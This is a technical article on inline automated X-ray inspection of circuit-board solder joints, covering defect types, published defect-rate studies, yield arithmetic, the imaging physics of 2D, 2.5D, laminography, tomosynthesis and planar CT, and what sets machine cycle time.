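# Throughput and cost of inline automated X-ray inspection of circuit boards

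## Why factories X-ray circuit boards

Automated X-ray inspection (AXI) checks the solder joints on assembled circuit boards. A machine takes X-ray images of a board, and software measures each joint in the images to determine whether it passes. Electronics factories use AXI mainly for joints underneath chip packages, which are hidden from cameras. The machine can stand in a separate test area or inline, meaning in the production line itself, where every board passes through it. An inline machine has to be accurate and also fast enough to keep pace with the line, because the boards behind it wait while it works.

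Solder holds each component in place on a board and carries current between the component and the copper tracks. A large board has thousands of solder joints, and one bad joint can stop the product working. Some bad joints cause more trouble because they work when the board leaves the factory and fail later, at the customer's site.

### The production line

Erik Schwulera of Siemens, writing in Circuits Assembly, describes a standard production line at the company's plant in Erlangen, Germany. A printer pushes solder paste, a mix of fine solder grains and flux, through a stencil onto the copper pads of the bare board. A second machine checks how much paste has landed on each pad and where. Placement machines then set between 50 and 1,500 components on the wet paste of each board. The board passes through a reflow oven, which melts the paste, and the solder hardens into joints as it cools.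 Finally, in automated optical inspection (AOI), cameras photograph the board and software looks for misplaced components, bridges of solder and joints that have not closed.

The Erlangen list ends there. Factories that also use X-rays usually put the X-ray machine after the cameras and before the electrical tests. *Deep Learning Based Defect Detection for Solder Joints* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include staff of the test-equipment company Keysight, describes this order. In-circuit test touches probes to points on the board and measures components and connections one by one. Functional test switches the board on and checks that it works as intended.

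Defects are cheaper to catch before the soldering oven, while a crooked part is still easy to move, but inspection at that stage can't catch them all because the oven removes some defects and creates others. Oresjo (2006), writing as an engineer at the instrument maker Agilent in *What to Consider when Designing a Universal Test Strategy Tool*, calls the oven "the defect transformation box". Misaligned parts can pull themselves straight as the solder melts, and a thin deposit of paste can still make an acceptable joint. Other parts that looked fine fail to solder, and solder can bridge gaps that should stay open. Some boards also go through a wave of molten solder, which joins components whose pins pass through holes in the board. In Agilent's studies, this step contributed around half of all defects.

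### Joints that a camera cannot see

Optical inspection works well on packages whose metal legs stick out at the sides. A ball grid array (BGA) instead has a grid of solder balls on its underside, which melt in the oven and fuse to a matching grid of pads on the board. According to Nicholson, Mitchard and colleagues (2006), in *Development of an In-Line X-Ray System for Automated Inspection of Defects*, designers like BGAs because they fit many hundreds of connections in a small area, and because the short path to the board helps both the signals and the cooling. But the package covers its own joints, and repairing one bad ball means replacing the entire package. The largest BGAs on network equipment now measure 60 to 70 mm along a side and have thousands of connections, according to Bruno and Gustafson's *Head-on-Pillow Defect Detection*, a study from the telecoms company Ericsson.

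X-rays can show joints hidden beneath a package because solder consists of heavy metals, which absorb X-rays strongly, while the board and the package's plastic let most of them through, so the joints stand out. In *3D X-ray CT for BGA/CGA Workmanship Defect Detection*, Ghaffarian (2012) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory rated X-ray inspection excellent for voids, the amount of solder and bridges, but poor for cracks, open contacts and cold joints. An optical microscope received nearly the opposite ratings, but it is no use on the balls beneath a package, so the factory has to accept the weaknesses of X-rays for those joints. In guidance for users of its chips, Texas Instruments (2014) calls 3D X-ray inspection, which images a board in layers, the best available production method for detecting BGA solder defects. It also advises rechecking the joints that the machine flags, since some will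 be good.

### What goes wrong with a joint

A short is a bridge of solder between two joints that should stay apart. Altium, which makes board-design software, warns that a short can do serious damage as soon as someone powers up the board.

Electrical tests often find open solder joints, which make no connection, but they can miss them. Shinde, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an Analog Front-End Using NINO ASIC for Mini-ICAL*, describe amplifier boards that the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai ordered for a particle detector. The factory measured supply voltages, current, the connection of the output pins and the output signals, and passed the boards. In the laboratory, 22% of the first lot proved faulty, not counting boards damaged in transport. X-ray images showed that pins of the main chip had never soldered properly. On one board with all eight channels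 dead, the bad pin was the power pin. Reheating repaired the faulty boards. The institute then made X-ray scanning mandatory, and every board of the next lot worked. The chip was in a small leadless package, not a BGA, but its contacts are similarly hard to see. Shinde and colleagues do not report how many boards of the later lot the X-ray check rejected, so the clean result may owe as much to better soldering as to inspection.

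A joint with too little solder usually conducts, so it tends to pass the electrical tests. But it has less metal to take mechanical strain, and some of these joints fail in use.

Voids are bubbles inside the solder. *Robust BGA Void Detection Using Multi Directional Scan Algorithms* (2019) links them to a shorter device life. According to a 2008 guide in Circuits Assembly, almost every joint contains some voiding, and engineers disagree about how much is acceptable. Nicholson and colleagues proposed, as a starting point for their software, accepting voids smaller than 10% of the smallest ball measurement. The guide recommends tracking voiding over time, because a rise or fall is a sensitive sign that something in the process has changed.

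Head-in-pillow is the defect that troubles BGA users most. In *Telecommunications Case Studies Address Head-In-Pillow (Hnp) Defects*, Nowland, Coyle and colleagues explain how it forms. The package bends as it heats, lifting some balls off the paste, so ball and paste melt separately. When they meet again, an oxide skin or contamination can keep them from merging, and the ball ends up resting in a dent in the solder below without fusing to it. One 144-ball package was 70 micrometres out of flat at room temperature and 137 at 220 °C. Yields with that package fell as low as 10%. Printing extra paste at the vulnerable positions raised them to about 80% but caused some new shorts.

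The defect is dangerous because metal surfaces that merely touch can still conduct electricity. Nowland and colleagues cut through one joint in which the ball and paste had connected over only 30 to 40% of the normal area, and judged that it would pass all routine factory tests. They knew of no data for predicting when such a joint would fail. Bruno and Gustafson found the defect hard to judge even in good X-ray images.

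### Every board, or a sample

For years many manufacturers owned X-ray machines but kept them off the production line. Nicholson and colleagues found that manufacturers used the machines for debugging and were reluctant to use them on the line because an X-ray step could slow the whole line. The researchers were building a prototype for a line that allowed less than 30 seconds to inspect a ball grid array (BGA).

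An offline machine has no such limit. Bernard, in *Integrated Test and Inspection*, describes it as a tool for failure analysis, since an operator can tilt the board through steep angles and study a suspect joint at high resolution. An inline machine is faster, but it cannot tilt the board, and its conveyor restricts the width of board it can take. Bernard, who worked for Dage, a maker of X-ray machines, recommends owning both and using the inline machine to find suspect joints and the offline one to confirm them.

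Offline inspection often covers only a sample of boards, but some factories inspect every board this way. EFFRA's *Pilot*, an undated project page from a European manufacturing-research association, describes one such case at Siemens's plant in Amberg, where the X-ray machine stood in a separate test area and took boards in batches. The machine was slow enough to be the bottleneck, and adding more was too expensive to be the obvious remedy. Inline inspection is also under time pressure. An article in I-Connect007 says that the line's throughput normally determines how deeply an inline X-ray machine inspects, although the aim of avoiding mistakes should determine this.

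Whether a sample is good enough depends on how defects arise. A badly cut stencil affects many boards in a row, so a few images will show the problem. But if a defect affects only one board in several hundred, a factory that images 5% of its output should expect to find about 5% of the cases.

### The 2007 studies

The largest open body of evidence on these questions is almost twenty years old. For *Results from 2007 Industry Defect Level and Test Effectiveness Studies*, Oresjo gathered inspection records from 14 companies, eight in Asia, four in Europe and two in the Americas. The records covered 726,091 boards of 1,138 types, and 3.7 billion solder joints. Oresjo was an independent consultant by then, but Agilent had asked for the study and had a commercial interest in the outcome, since all the data came from users of its 5DX 3D X-ray system.

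The study's results are in defects per million opportunities (DPMO). Each joint counts as one opportunity and at most one defect. An industry scheme that Circuits Assembly described in 2008 also counts components and their placement as opportunities, so the two methods can give different rates for the same board.

Across all 14 companies, the machines found 1.2 million defects that operators confirmed and marked for repair, an average of 327 DPMO. A few companies were below 50 DPMO, and one was above 2,000. Operators marked another 245 joints per million as borderline but not bad enough to repair.

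Insufficient solder made up 31% of the defects, misaligned components 23%, missing components 14%, opens 13%, shorts 10% and raised components 6%. Oresjo considered insufficient solder, misalignment and raised components, which together made up about 61% of the total, very likely to pass electrical tests. He also examined ten randomly chosen board types and called a defect systematic if it occurred at the same position on at least 3% of the boards. By that rough measure, 27% of defects were systematic and 73% random, so a factory that inspects only a sample of its boards would miss many defects.

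The figure of 327 includes only defects that the X-ray machine detected. It leaves out defects that the machine missed and those caught earlier by the cameras or human inspectors that most of the companies had upstream. The same caution applies to the apparent progress since 1999, when a similar Agilent study found 1,083 DPMO with borderline joints included, compared with 572 on the same basis in 2007. Oresjo himself attributed part of the fall to heavier use of inspection before the X-ray step.

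His second set of results comes from nine trials, at nine sites, that compared the tests directly. The factories built 421 boards in total and ran them through one test after another, repairing nothing in between except shorts at in-circuit test, so each method had nearly the same chance to find each defect. The factory's own staff, not the machine's maker, decided what was a defect, and they counted 865. The 3D X-ray machine found 779 of them, or 90%, including 536 that no other method found. In-circuit test found 226, or 26%. The third method, which was optical inspection, human inspection or functional test depending on the site, found 209, or 24%.

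These percentages count only defects that at least one method found, so they overstate the share of all defects that each method catches. The comparison also favours X-rays, because an X-ray machine measures the shape and amount of solder and can report a thin joint that still conducts, while in-circuit test reports only existing electrical faults. Much of the gap between 90% and 26% consists of joints that were substandard but working. The value of finding them depends on how many would have failed later, which the trials did not measure. X-rays could not replace the electrical tests, because in-circuit test alone found 53 of the 86 defects that the X-ray machine missed.

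### From defect rate to yield

A rate of 327 per million sounds small until it meets the number of joints on a board. If each joint fails independently of the others, the share of boards with no defective joint is

yield = (1 − DPMO/1,000,000)^joints

For a board with 2,500 joints at 327 DPMO this is 0.999673 multiplied by itself 2,500 times, or about 44%. More than half the boards would need a repair. The formula punishes large boards severely:

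| DPMO | 2,500 joints | 5,000 joints | 10,000 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 327 | 44% | 19% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Real yields are usually higher than this because defects cluster. According to Oresjo's 2006 paper, assuming that defects are independent is reasonable at very low defect rates but not at medium and high ones, where defects tend to gather on certain boards. Optimum Design's *What's 'World Class' for Solder Joint DPMO?*, a contract assembler's blog post, gives the example of one misaligned 144-pin package, which can ruin 144 joints on a single board.

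Suppose a factory builds 1,000 boards with 2,500 joints each, and 327 joints per million are bad, or about 818 in total. If the bad joints were scattered at random, they would spoil around 560 boards, for a yield of 44%. If they all came from misaligned 144-pin packages, with one such package to a board, they would spoil six boards, for a yield of over 99%. Actual yield at this defect rate lies somewhere between, and the DPMO figure alone is not enough to determine it.

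Averaging over factories has a similar effect. If two plants make equal numbers of that same board, one at 50 DPMO and the other at 604, their yields are 88% and 22%, so 55% of all their boards are clean. Calculating the yield from their average of 327 DPMO would give only 44%.

### Newer defect rates

More recent figures rest on less evidence. Ray Prasad, a consultant who had worked at Boeing and Intel, wrote in SMT007 Magazine's *SMT Solver* column of June 2019 that he had seen 6 defects per million on one Intel product and 4.5 at an assembler in Malaysia. He called anything under 50 very rare, and said that fewer than one company in ten got more than 90% of its boards right first time. Those two claims are consistent, since the yield formula gives 90% for a board with 2,500 joints at about 42 defects per million, but they come from one consultant's experience rather than a survey. Prasad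 also repeats the 1999 study's finding that BGA joints had 600 defects per million, against 1,400 for packages with bent metal legs and 4,000 for pins soldered through holes. On these numbers, the reason to X-ray BGAs is that their joints are hidden, and has little to do with how often they fail.

The trade association IPC surveys assemblers every two years. McCoy's *Four Things to Know About IPC's Recently Released "Quality Benchmarks for the Electronics Assembly Industry"* reports that more of the roughly 50 companies surveyed had begun to track defects per million opportunities (DPMO), but IPC publishes the average defect rate only in the full report, which it sells.

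The lowest recent figure comes from Erlangen, where Siemens says that software for tracing the causes of defects brought the defect rate below 3.4 per million opportunities. This is the company's own account of a proof-of-concept project. The figure is also hard to compare with Oresjo's 327, because the only inspection Siemens lists after the oven is optical, which would have missed bad joints under a BGA.

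## How 2D, 2.5D and 3D X-ray images are made

Machines that X-ray circuit boards use a tube to send a cone of X-rays through the board and a detector on the far side to record how much radiation arrives at each point. The result is a shadow picture, dark where the rays crossed a lot of heavy material. 2D, 2.5D and 3D machines differ in where they place the tube, board and detector, how many pictures they take, and what their software computes from the pictures.

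### Why solder stands out

A beam of intensity I0 that passes through a material of thickness x comes out with intensity

I = I0 · exp(−μx)

The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the material, its density and the energy of the X-rays. Tables from NIST, the US standards institute, give the coefficient per gram for each element. Most lead-free solder consists mainly of tin. At 60 keV, an energy well within the range that board inspection uses, tin's μ works out at 46 per centimetre, so 0.15 mm of tin stops half the beam. Most other parts of a board stop far less:

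| Layer | Thickness | Share of the beam that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Solder ball (tin) | 0.5 mm | 10% |
| Copper track | 0.035 mm | 95% |
| Silicon chip | 0.7 mm | 95% |
| Glass, standing in for the bare board | 1.6 mm | 92% |
| Copper heat sink | 3 mm | 2% |

The heat sink is the exception. Enough copper above a package darkens the whole image and leaves little contrast for the joints.

Thickness matters as much as material. If a void takes up 0.1 mm of the ray's path through that 0.5 mm ball, 16% of the beam gets through instead of 10%, and the void appears as a bright spot. Image intensifiers, an older kind of detector, need a contrast of at least about 2%, according to Roth's *X-ray Inspection of Lead-free Solder Joints*. By the formula, 2% corresponds to roughly 4 µm of tin. Roth reports that digital detectors resolve contrast about four times as finely.

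Roth, who worked for the X-ray machine maker phoenix|x-ray, was responding to a worry in the early 2000s that lead-free joints would be too faint to inspect. Absorption per gram rises roughly with the cube of the atomic number, which would make lead (82) absorb over four times as much as tin (50). But each element's absorption jumps at the energy where X-rays can eject its innermost electrons. This happens at about 30 keV for tin and 88 keV for lead, so between those energies tin absorbs more than the cube rule suggests. At 60 keV, lead's μ is only 9% higher than tin's according to NIST, even though lead is much denser.

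### Magnification and field of view

Because the X-rays spread out from the source, the shadow on the detector is larger than the object. Geometric magnification is the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to board. With the board 50 mm from the source and the detector 500 mm from it, the shadow is ten times the size of the object, and a detector pixel 50 µm wide covers 5 µm of board.

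The size of the X-ray source limits how much detail magnification can reveal. X-rays come from a spot on the tube's target, not from a point, so every shadow has a blurred edge. Electronic Design's *Lead-Free Solder Drives X-Ray Inspection*, also from phoenix|x-ray, identifies this blur as the limit on resolution at high magnification. At the scale of the board, the blur is the width of the spot multiplied by (1 − 1/M), where M is the magnification, so raising M brings the blur closer to the full width of the spot. A smaller spot gives a sharper image but can withstand less power, so fewer X-rays reach the detector each second.

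Finer resolution also shrinks the field of view, because the detector has a fixed number of pixels. Nordson MATRIX's *X-Series SMT setup*, a 2017 data sheet for an inline machine, lists a detector with 5 million pixels and a resolution down to 5 µm per pixel. At that setting one image covers 125 mm², a patch about 11 mm square. At 10 µm per pixel it covers four times the area. The machine takes boards up to 460 by 360 mm, and imaging all of such a board once would take:

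| Board covered by one pixel | Area per image | Images for the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 125 mm² | 1,325 |
| 10 µm | 500 mm² | 331 |
| 20 µm | 2,000 mm² | 83 |

These counts do not account for overlap between neighbouring images, and 2.5D and 3D methods need several views of each patch. In practice, factories use the finest setting only where a joint requires it.

A detector with more pixels eases the trade-off between resolution and field of view. GÖPEL electronic's *Automatic X-Ray Inspection with X Line · 3D* lists a typical resolution of 10 to 20 µm and a field of view of 46 to 96 mm. If the finest resolution goes with the narrowest field, the field is 4,600 to 4,800 pixels across. The same calculation gives about 2,000 pixels for a machine that Teradyne sold in 2005.

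Laboratory instruments show much finer detail but take longer. Slides from the IEEE SCV Electronics Packaging Chapter (2024) show a 12-hour scan of a cracked connection inside a chip package at 0.25 µm.

### One view from straight above

In 2D imaging the source, the board and the detector line up vertically, and the machine takes one picture of each patch. The grey level at each point depends on how much metal the ray passed through. Software can therefore turn a picture of a joint into a profile of its thickness and measure its length, width and slope. In *2-D or 3-D X-ray Changing board topologies cloud the issue*, Silva describes this step as common to 2D and 3D machines. Silva worked at Nicolet Imaging Systems, which made both.

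A single vertical view works well on boards with components on one side only. Bridges, missing balls and voids visibly change the shadow. Open joints under a BGA are harder to find because the ball is wider than the solder that joins it to the pad, so its shadow covers the fault. According to Silva, the ball and pad on some plastic packages appear as two rings whose diameters reveal an open joint.

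The method works poorly when a board has components on both sides. If a board 1.6 mm thick has identical BGAs directly opposite each other, each with 0.5 mm balls spaced 1 mm apart, every lower ball lies exactly behind an upper one when viewed from straight above. Each pair lets through about 1% of the beam and appears as a single dark disc. If one ball is missing, 10% gets through and software can detect the brighter disc, but the image does not show which side has the fault. The same is true of a void. Overlap can also make a sound board look faulty. In Silva's example, a resistor under the pins of a chip looks like a bridge between them.

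Some manufacturers avoid this by inspecting the first side before they mount anything on the second. That requires a second pass through an X-ray machine, and the joints on the first side go through the oven again after being inspected.

### Slanted views

2.5D imaging adds pictures taken at an angle, so that the ball no longer hides the place where it meets the pad. The machine either moves the detector to one side or tilts the board. Tilting the board moves the joint away from the source, which reduces magnification somewhat. I-Connect007 describes an offline design that carries the detector on a curved guide, which tilts up to 60 degrees from the vertical and turns through a full circle. Nordson MATRIX's inline machine reaches 40 degrees.

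Slanted views also pull apart objects at different heights. If two objects differ in height by h, a view at angle θ from the vertical shifts them apart by

shift = h · tan θ

measured at the scale of the board. All the 3D methods rest on this relation too.

In the board with opposite BGAs, the centres of the upper and lower balls are about 2.1 mm apart in height. The best view, at 19 degrees diagonally across the grid, shifts the lower balls by 0.71 mm and puts each one in the gap between four upper balls. A view at 25 degrees along a row shifts them by 1 mm, a whole step of the grid, and hides each one behind the next upper ball. The programmer therefore has to choose the angle for each pair of packages. If the balls in each grid are only 0.8 mm apart, even the best angle leaves less than 0.1 mm between upper and lower balls in the image. Because the beam is a cone, the angle also changes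 across the image, so a setting that clears the middle of the package may not clear its edges.

### Laminography: blurring all layers but one

Laminography was one of the first practical 3D methods for circuit boards, and Agilent's 5DX, the machine behind Oresjo's 2007 figures, used it. The X-ray source circles above the board while the detector circles in step below. The two movements cancel out at one height, the focal plane, so each point there stays on the same spot of the detector and looks sharp. Anything above or below that plane moves across the detector during the scan and blurs into a ring.

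The same formula gives the ring's radius. At a slant of 30 degrees, a ball 2.1 mm from the focal plane traces a ring with a radius of 1.2 mm, which is more than the distance to its neighbours. The opposite BGA therefore blurs into a fairly even grey, and the near one stands out. The blurring happens in the detector during the exposure, so the method needs little computing.

But the haze remains in the image. Electronic Design's *PCB Inspection Shifts to AXI* (2005) explains that the grey level of a solder ball is averaged with that of whatever lies under it, so a good ball over a capacitor can look like a bad ball over bare board. The article comes from Teradyne, which was selling a rival method. Silva makes the same complaint and also favoured that method. SMT007 Magazine's *Introduction to Inline AXI Technology* (2014) also describes laminographic images as low in contrast, but with comparatively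 sharp edges.

Each scan also yields only one layer. To image the other side of the board, the machine has to move the board up or down and scan again. Because boards sag, the machine first has to map the board's height with a laser to put the focal plane in the right place.

### Tomosynthesis: computing layers from a few views

Tomosynthesis replaces the continuous sweep with a small number of separate pictures from different angles. Software can bring any height into focus after the scan. It calculates how far features at that height have shifted in each picture, slides the pictures back by that amount and adds them together. Features at the chosen height line up and reinforce each other. An object at another height leaves one faint copy per picture, so with eight pictures each copy is one-eighth as dark as the original.

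Makers collect the views in different ways. Silva describes a machine that steers the X-ray beam electronically and takes eight slanted images on one large detector. Other makers surround the board with an array of cameras. Teradyne's machine keeps the source and detector still. The source emits a wide cone of X-rays, and software divides the detector into nine regions, each recording a different patch of the board from a different direction. As the board steps through the machine, all nine regions record every patch, and the software sorts the images by patch.

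Teradyne also changed its software to combine the views by taking the maximum value at each point instead of the average, so an obstruction that covers the point in only some views drops out. According to the article, at least one view of every joint will be clear. This seems likely at first for the board with opposite BGAs, because the lower balls cover only about 20% of the area. If they were scattered at random, the chance of their blocking a point in all nine views would be less than one in a million.

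However, solder balls sit on a grid. Suppose a machine takes eight evenly spaced views at a slant of 25 degrees. In the four views that point along the rows and columns, the lower balls shift by exactly one grid step and stay hidden behind the upper ones. In the four diagonal views, they still overlap partly. EPP Europe reports that Viscom, a German maker of inspection machines, recommends irregularly placed views for BGAs because regularly spaced views of a regular grid produce false structures in the result. Viscom's product manager says that 3D imaging needs at least nine views, and sometimes more when components sit opposite each other.

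2.5D and tomosynthesis can start from the same slanted pictures, but they process them differently. In 2.5D, software measures the joint directly in each picture, with everything above and below it still in view, while tomosynthesis software first merges the pictures into an image of one layer and measures the joint there. The US patent *X-Ray Inspection System Having On-Axis and Off-Axis Sensors* (2007) shows both routes in one flow chart, where the vertical and slanted images go straight to analysis and also to a circuit that reconstructs layers for a second analysis. Nordson MATRIX's X2.5 model takes vertical and slanted views, and its X3 adds 3D reconstruction on the same platform.

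### Planar computed tomography: a full circle of views

Hospital scanners use computed tomography (CT), which computes a complete volume from pictures taken all round the patient. CT also suits small electronic parts, but it works less well on circuit boards because they are wide and flat. To turn a 400 mm wide board edge-on to the beam, a machine has to keep the board's centre at least 200 mm from the source, which limits the magnification and therefore the resolution. The rays then have to cross the board's full width. Based on the glass figure in the table above, only about four photons in ten billion would get through, even without any solder. ZEISS's *XRM vs 2.5D Laminography Techniques* identifies this shortage of photons and the loss of resolution as the two main limits of ordinary CT on flat, dense samples.

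Planar CT keeps the board flat. The rays cross it at a fixed slant, and the machine takes pictures from many directions in a full circle around a vertical axis. Dreier and Hållstedt (2025), who work for the X-ray source maker Excillum, point out that this lets the board stay close to the source, where magnification and intensity are highest.

Shichiro's *Development of super high-speed CT X-ray automatic inspection system* explains how Omron built a CT machine for production lines. Its older VT-X700 held the source still, moved the board and the detector in circles, and stopped for every picture to avoid blur. The VT-X750 of 2017 holds the board still and moves the source and the detector continuously. The software records where both were at each exposure and uses those positions to reduce the blur. With the heavy board stage at rest, Omron could shrink the circles to about 60% of their former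 radius. The machine takes seconds per field of view, whereas three years earlier SMT007 Magazine had judged CT unsuitable for volume production because a scan took dozens of minutes.

Viewing from many directions helps when BGAs are on opposite sides of the board. At a slant of 25 degrees, the lower balls block a ray through the centre of an upper ball in only about a third of the directions round the circle. Software can also combine the views in better ways than adding them up. Viscom's machines can use filtered back-projection, which sharpens each picture before spreading it back through the volume. EPP Europe reports that this gives better slices of BGAs but needs more computing time. Nordson MATRIX uses an iterative method, which starts from a trial volume, calculates the pictures it would produce, compares them with the real ones and corrects the volume step by step.

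The volume can be cut in any direction, including vertically through a row of balls, but vertical cuts are less reliable than horizontal ones. The pictures are taken in a full circle around the vertical axis, but none is taken from the side, so the volume lacks some of the information about depth and details stretch vertically. According to *LaminoDiff* (2026), this stretching makes copper from one layer of a multilayer board leak into the image of the next, which can obscure where a connection between layers ends. Dreier and Hållstedt found similar artefacts in vertical cuts through a stack of memory chips, where the horizontal cuts clearly showed voids. Very dense parts cause further errors because they filter out the low-energy X-rays first, so the simple attenuation formula no longer holds.

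Von Trapp and Mathers, in *Revolutionizing Semiconductor Quality*, also mention artefacts in planar CT images of flat components. Mathers manages products at Nordson, which sells a version of planar CT that takes more pictures from more angles to remedy this. The extra pictures take more time and expose the components to more radiation.

### What sellers mean by "3D"

Makers do not agree on these names. ZEISS calls computed laminography "2.5D", while Comet Yxlon's *Limitations of 2D X-ray inspection* presents laminography as 3D. Nikon's *Tilted CT* is also laminography. In older machines, "laminography" meant imaging one layer per scan by using movement to blur the others. *Laminography as a tool for imaging large-size samples with high resolution* (2024) uses the word for CT with a tilted axis of rotation, which is essentially the geometry of planar CT.

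Viscom builds a "3D" image from as few as nine views, while Nikon's system uses thousands. GÖPEL lets the programmer choose how many slanted views to take so that the inspection fits the available cycle time. A demonstration image made with plenty of time may therefore look much better than what the same machine produces on a fast line. A buyer should ask how many views the machine takes at the quoted speed, how steeply they slant, and whether the software computes a few layers or a whole volume. The slant matters because it sets the depth resolution. With 10 µm pixels, shifting a feature by one pixel takes a height difference of 12 µm at 40 degrees and 27 µm at 20 degrees.

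### Head-in-pillow

In a head-in-pillow joint, no solder is missing, so a vertical ray crosses almost the same amount of metal as in a good joint. This makes the defect much harder to find than a void. A single vertical view can show at most a change in outline, such as a ball narrower than its neighbours because it did not sink into the melted paste.

A slanted view can show the neck between ball and solder, and Nordson MATRIX has a dedicated head-in-pillow routine for such views. In an example in Dataweek, a slanted view of a suspect BGA joint showed a different shade of grey at the interface on one side, a sign that the joint had not fused completely. A CT scan then confirmed that the ball had a different shape from those around it. Board designers can also make inspection easier. The 2004 article in Electronic Design describes pads with a small extension, onto which solder flows only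 if it has wetted the pad. In a slanted view, software can easily detect whether solder is on the extension.

With 3D methods, software can examine a horizontal layer at the interface, but it has to find the right height. Packages like the one Nowland and colleagues studied are not flat, so a layer that cuts through the interface at one corner may cut through the middle of a ball at another. Omron's machine measures the bow of the board with a displacement sensor and corrects for it, and Viscom's software calculates a model of the board's sag. Both corrections are based on the shape of the board, but the package above it may bend differently.

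A vertical cut avoids having to choose a height, and EPP Europe gives a detached ball in the outer row of a BGA as a case where it helps. The missing side views matter here because a thin gap shows up best when rays run along it. Rays that slant 40 degrees from the vertical are at 50 degrees to the board, so none of them can run along a horizontal gap. The dent under a head-in-pillow ball is curved, so its steeper sides are more likely to show up than its flat bottom.

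Sometimes only an oxide layer separates the ball from the solder, and this layer is far thinner than a voxel on any production machine. All the methods then rely on the shape of the joint, so an unfused joint with a normal shape will pass.

### NASA's comparison of 2D and 3D

Ghaffarian tested how much 3D imaging adds to 2D, using parts whose damage a microscope could confirm. A single laboratory machine took vertical and slanted views in 2D mode. In 3D mode it rotated the sample in the beam and computed a volume, as in ordinary CT.

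The main samples were ceramic packages with 560 to 1,752 solder columns each instead of solder balls. Ghaffarian had repeatedly heated and cooled them. On the largest, the optical microscope showed tilted columns and microcracks in the outer rows. The 2D images showed lighter areas at the ends of some columns, which matched real damage, but the cracks would have been hard to identify without already knowing about them. The inner columns were even harder to inspect because the heat sink, the chip and the ceramic blocked too much of the beam.

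The 3D images clearly showed that columns had tilted, but not the damage to the joints, because the magnification was too low. The sample needed room to turn, so it couldn't sit as close to the source as in 2D mode. Ghaffarian had to cut the package out of its board to rotate it at all, and cutting closer to the package improved the images.

The second sample was a stack of four memory packages that had failed after cycling between −55 and +125 °C. Leads had separated from their pads, and the gaps were visible under the microscope but not in the 2D or 3D X-ray images. In 2D, the stacked leads and the copper mesh in the board hid the gaps, and in 3D the resolution was too low.

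So separating the layers helps little if the voxels are larger than the fault. Ghaffarian's results apply less to factory inspection, because the cracks came from ageing in a handful of unusual packages, and no production line cuts up its boards. Planar CT, which Ghaffarian did not test, avoids the 3D mode's handicap by keeping a flat board near the source. But inline machines usually work at 5 to 20 µm per pixel, which is also too coarse to show fine cracks.

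### The methods side by side

| Method | Views | Strengths | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | One, from straight above | Quick; shows bridges, missing balls and voids on single-sided boards | Merges both sides of the board; little sign of head-in-pillow |
| 2.5D | One or more slanted views, measured directly | Shows the neck between ball and pad | Every layer stays in the picture; opposite BGAs overlap at many angles |
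| Laminography, older type | A continuous circular sweep for each layer | Isolates one layer with little computing | Low contrast; a new scan for every height |
| Tomosynthesis | Typically eight or nine, sometimes more | Any layer from a single scan | Faint copies of other layers, worst where ball grids repeat |
| Planar CT | Many, around a full circle at a fixed slant | Best separation of opposite BGAs; allows vertical cuts | Flat horizontal gaps; more time and radiation |
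| Ordinary CT | Many, with the sample turning in the beam | Side views give full depth information | Large boards don't fit without cutting; lower magnification |

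## What sets the time per board

An X-ray machine can work inline only if its cycle time, the time between one board leaving it and the next, is no longer than the line's takt time. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Takt Time* defines takt time as available production time divided by customer demand, so a factory that works 480 minutes a day and sells 240 units a day has a takt time of two minutes. If orders rise, the takt time falls, and a machine that used to keep up may become the bottleneck.

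A cycle time just below the takt time may still be too long, because machines stop for calibration and shift changes. In *Improving SMT Yield with AOI and AXI Test Results Analysis*, a 2007 study from the contract manufacturer Flextronics, Zhao, Yu and colleagues assumed that an X-ray machine tests boards for 85% of its scheduled hours. At that rate, a 35-second cycle time averages out to 41 seconds per board. Switching between products also takes time. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Cycle Time* divides the changeover time by the number of pieces in the batch. A five-minute changeover therefore adds 15 seconds per board in a batch of 20 and 0.3 seconds in a batch of 1,000.

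### The parts of a cycle

For a machine that images a board one field of view at a time, the cycle time is

cycle time = handling + alignment + fields × (move + acquire) + extra reconstruction time

Handling means bringing the board in, clamping it and sending it out. For alignment, a camera locates reference marks on the board, because the conveyor doesn't stop every board in exactly the same place. The machine then moves to each field and acquires the views it needs there, which may be a single view for 2D imaging or a full circle of views for planar CT.

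Reconstruction turns the views into layers or a volume. It often adds little time, because the computer can process one field while the machine images the next. A board with eight fields that take 3.2 seconds each needs 25.6 seconds of imaging. If the computer needs 2 seconds per field, it finishes 2 seconds after imaging ends. If it needs 5 seconds, it falls further behind with every field and finishes 17.6 seconds after imaging ends. Omron added a graphics processor to its VT-X750 to keep up with the incoming images.

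aPriori's *Automated Xray Inspection*, part of the documentation for a cost-estimating program, uses a similar sum but replaces the fields with board area divided by scanning speed. That is convenient for a quick estimate. But it hides the two choices that affect the time most, namely how finely the machine images the board and how much of the board it images.

### Resolution and the number of fields

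Smaller voxels mean a smaller field of view, and so more fields. For a continuous area,

fields ≈ area / (pixels across × voxel width)²

Halving the voxel width halves the length and width of each field, so covering the same area takes four times as many fields. With a detector 3,000 pixels across and 10 µm voxels, a field is 30 mm wide, and eight fields cover an area of 120 by 60 mm. With 5 µm voxels, each field is 15 mm wide and the same area needs 32. At 3.2 seconds per field, the imaging time rises from 26 seconds to 102. The amount of computation grows even faster, because halving a voxel's width usually halves its height too, so the same piece of board contains eight times as many voxels.

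Small packages can be exceptions to this rule. A package 10 mm wide fits into a single field at either setting, while one 20 mm wide needs one field at the coarser setting and four at the finer. The time per field can also rise if the finer setting needs a smaller, weaker X-ray spot and therefore longer exposures.

Tall components can rule out the finer resolution settings, because high magnification brings the board close to the X-ray source. ViTrox's *V810Ai S3*, a data sheet for an inline machine, lists a maximum top-side component height of 50 mm at a resolution of 22 µm, but only 11 mm at 12 µm.

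### Inspecting less of the board

Zhao and colleagues measured how much time a factory can save by X-raying only some of the components on a board. The Flextronics plant in Shanghai had fourteen optical inspection machines but only three X-ray machines, all Agilent 5DXs, and boards piled up waiting for X-ray inspection. A second 5DX for each line would have cost too much, so the engineers went through up to six months of inspection records and removed from the X-ray program components that had shown no defects. They kept all the BGAs in the program, and the optical machines still checked every component.

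| Board | Pins X-rayed, before | Pins X-rayed, after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 56% | 184 s | 85 s |
| B | 99% | 50% | 226 s | 90 s |
| C | 98% | 54% | 305 s | 80 s |
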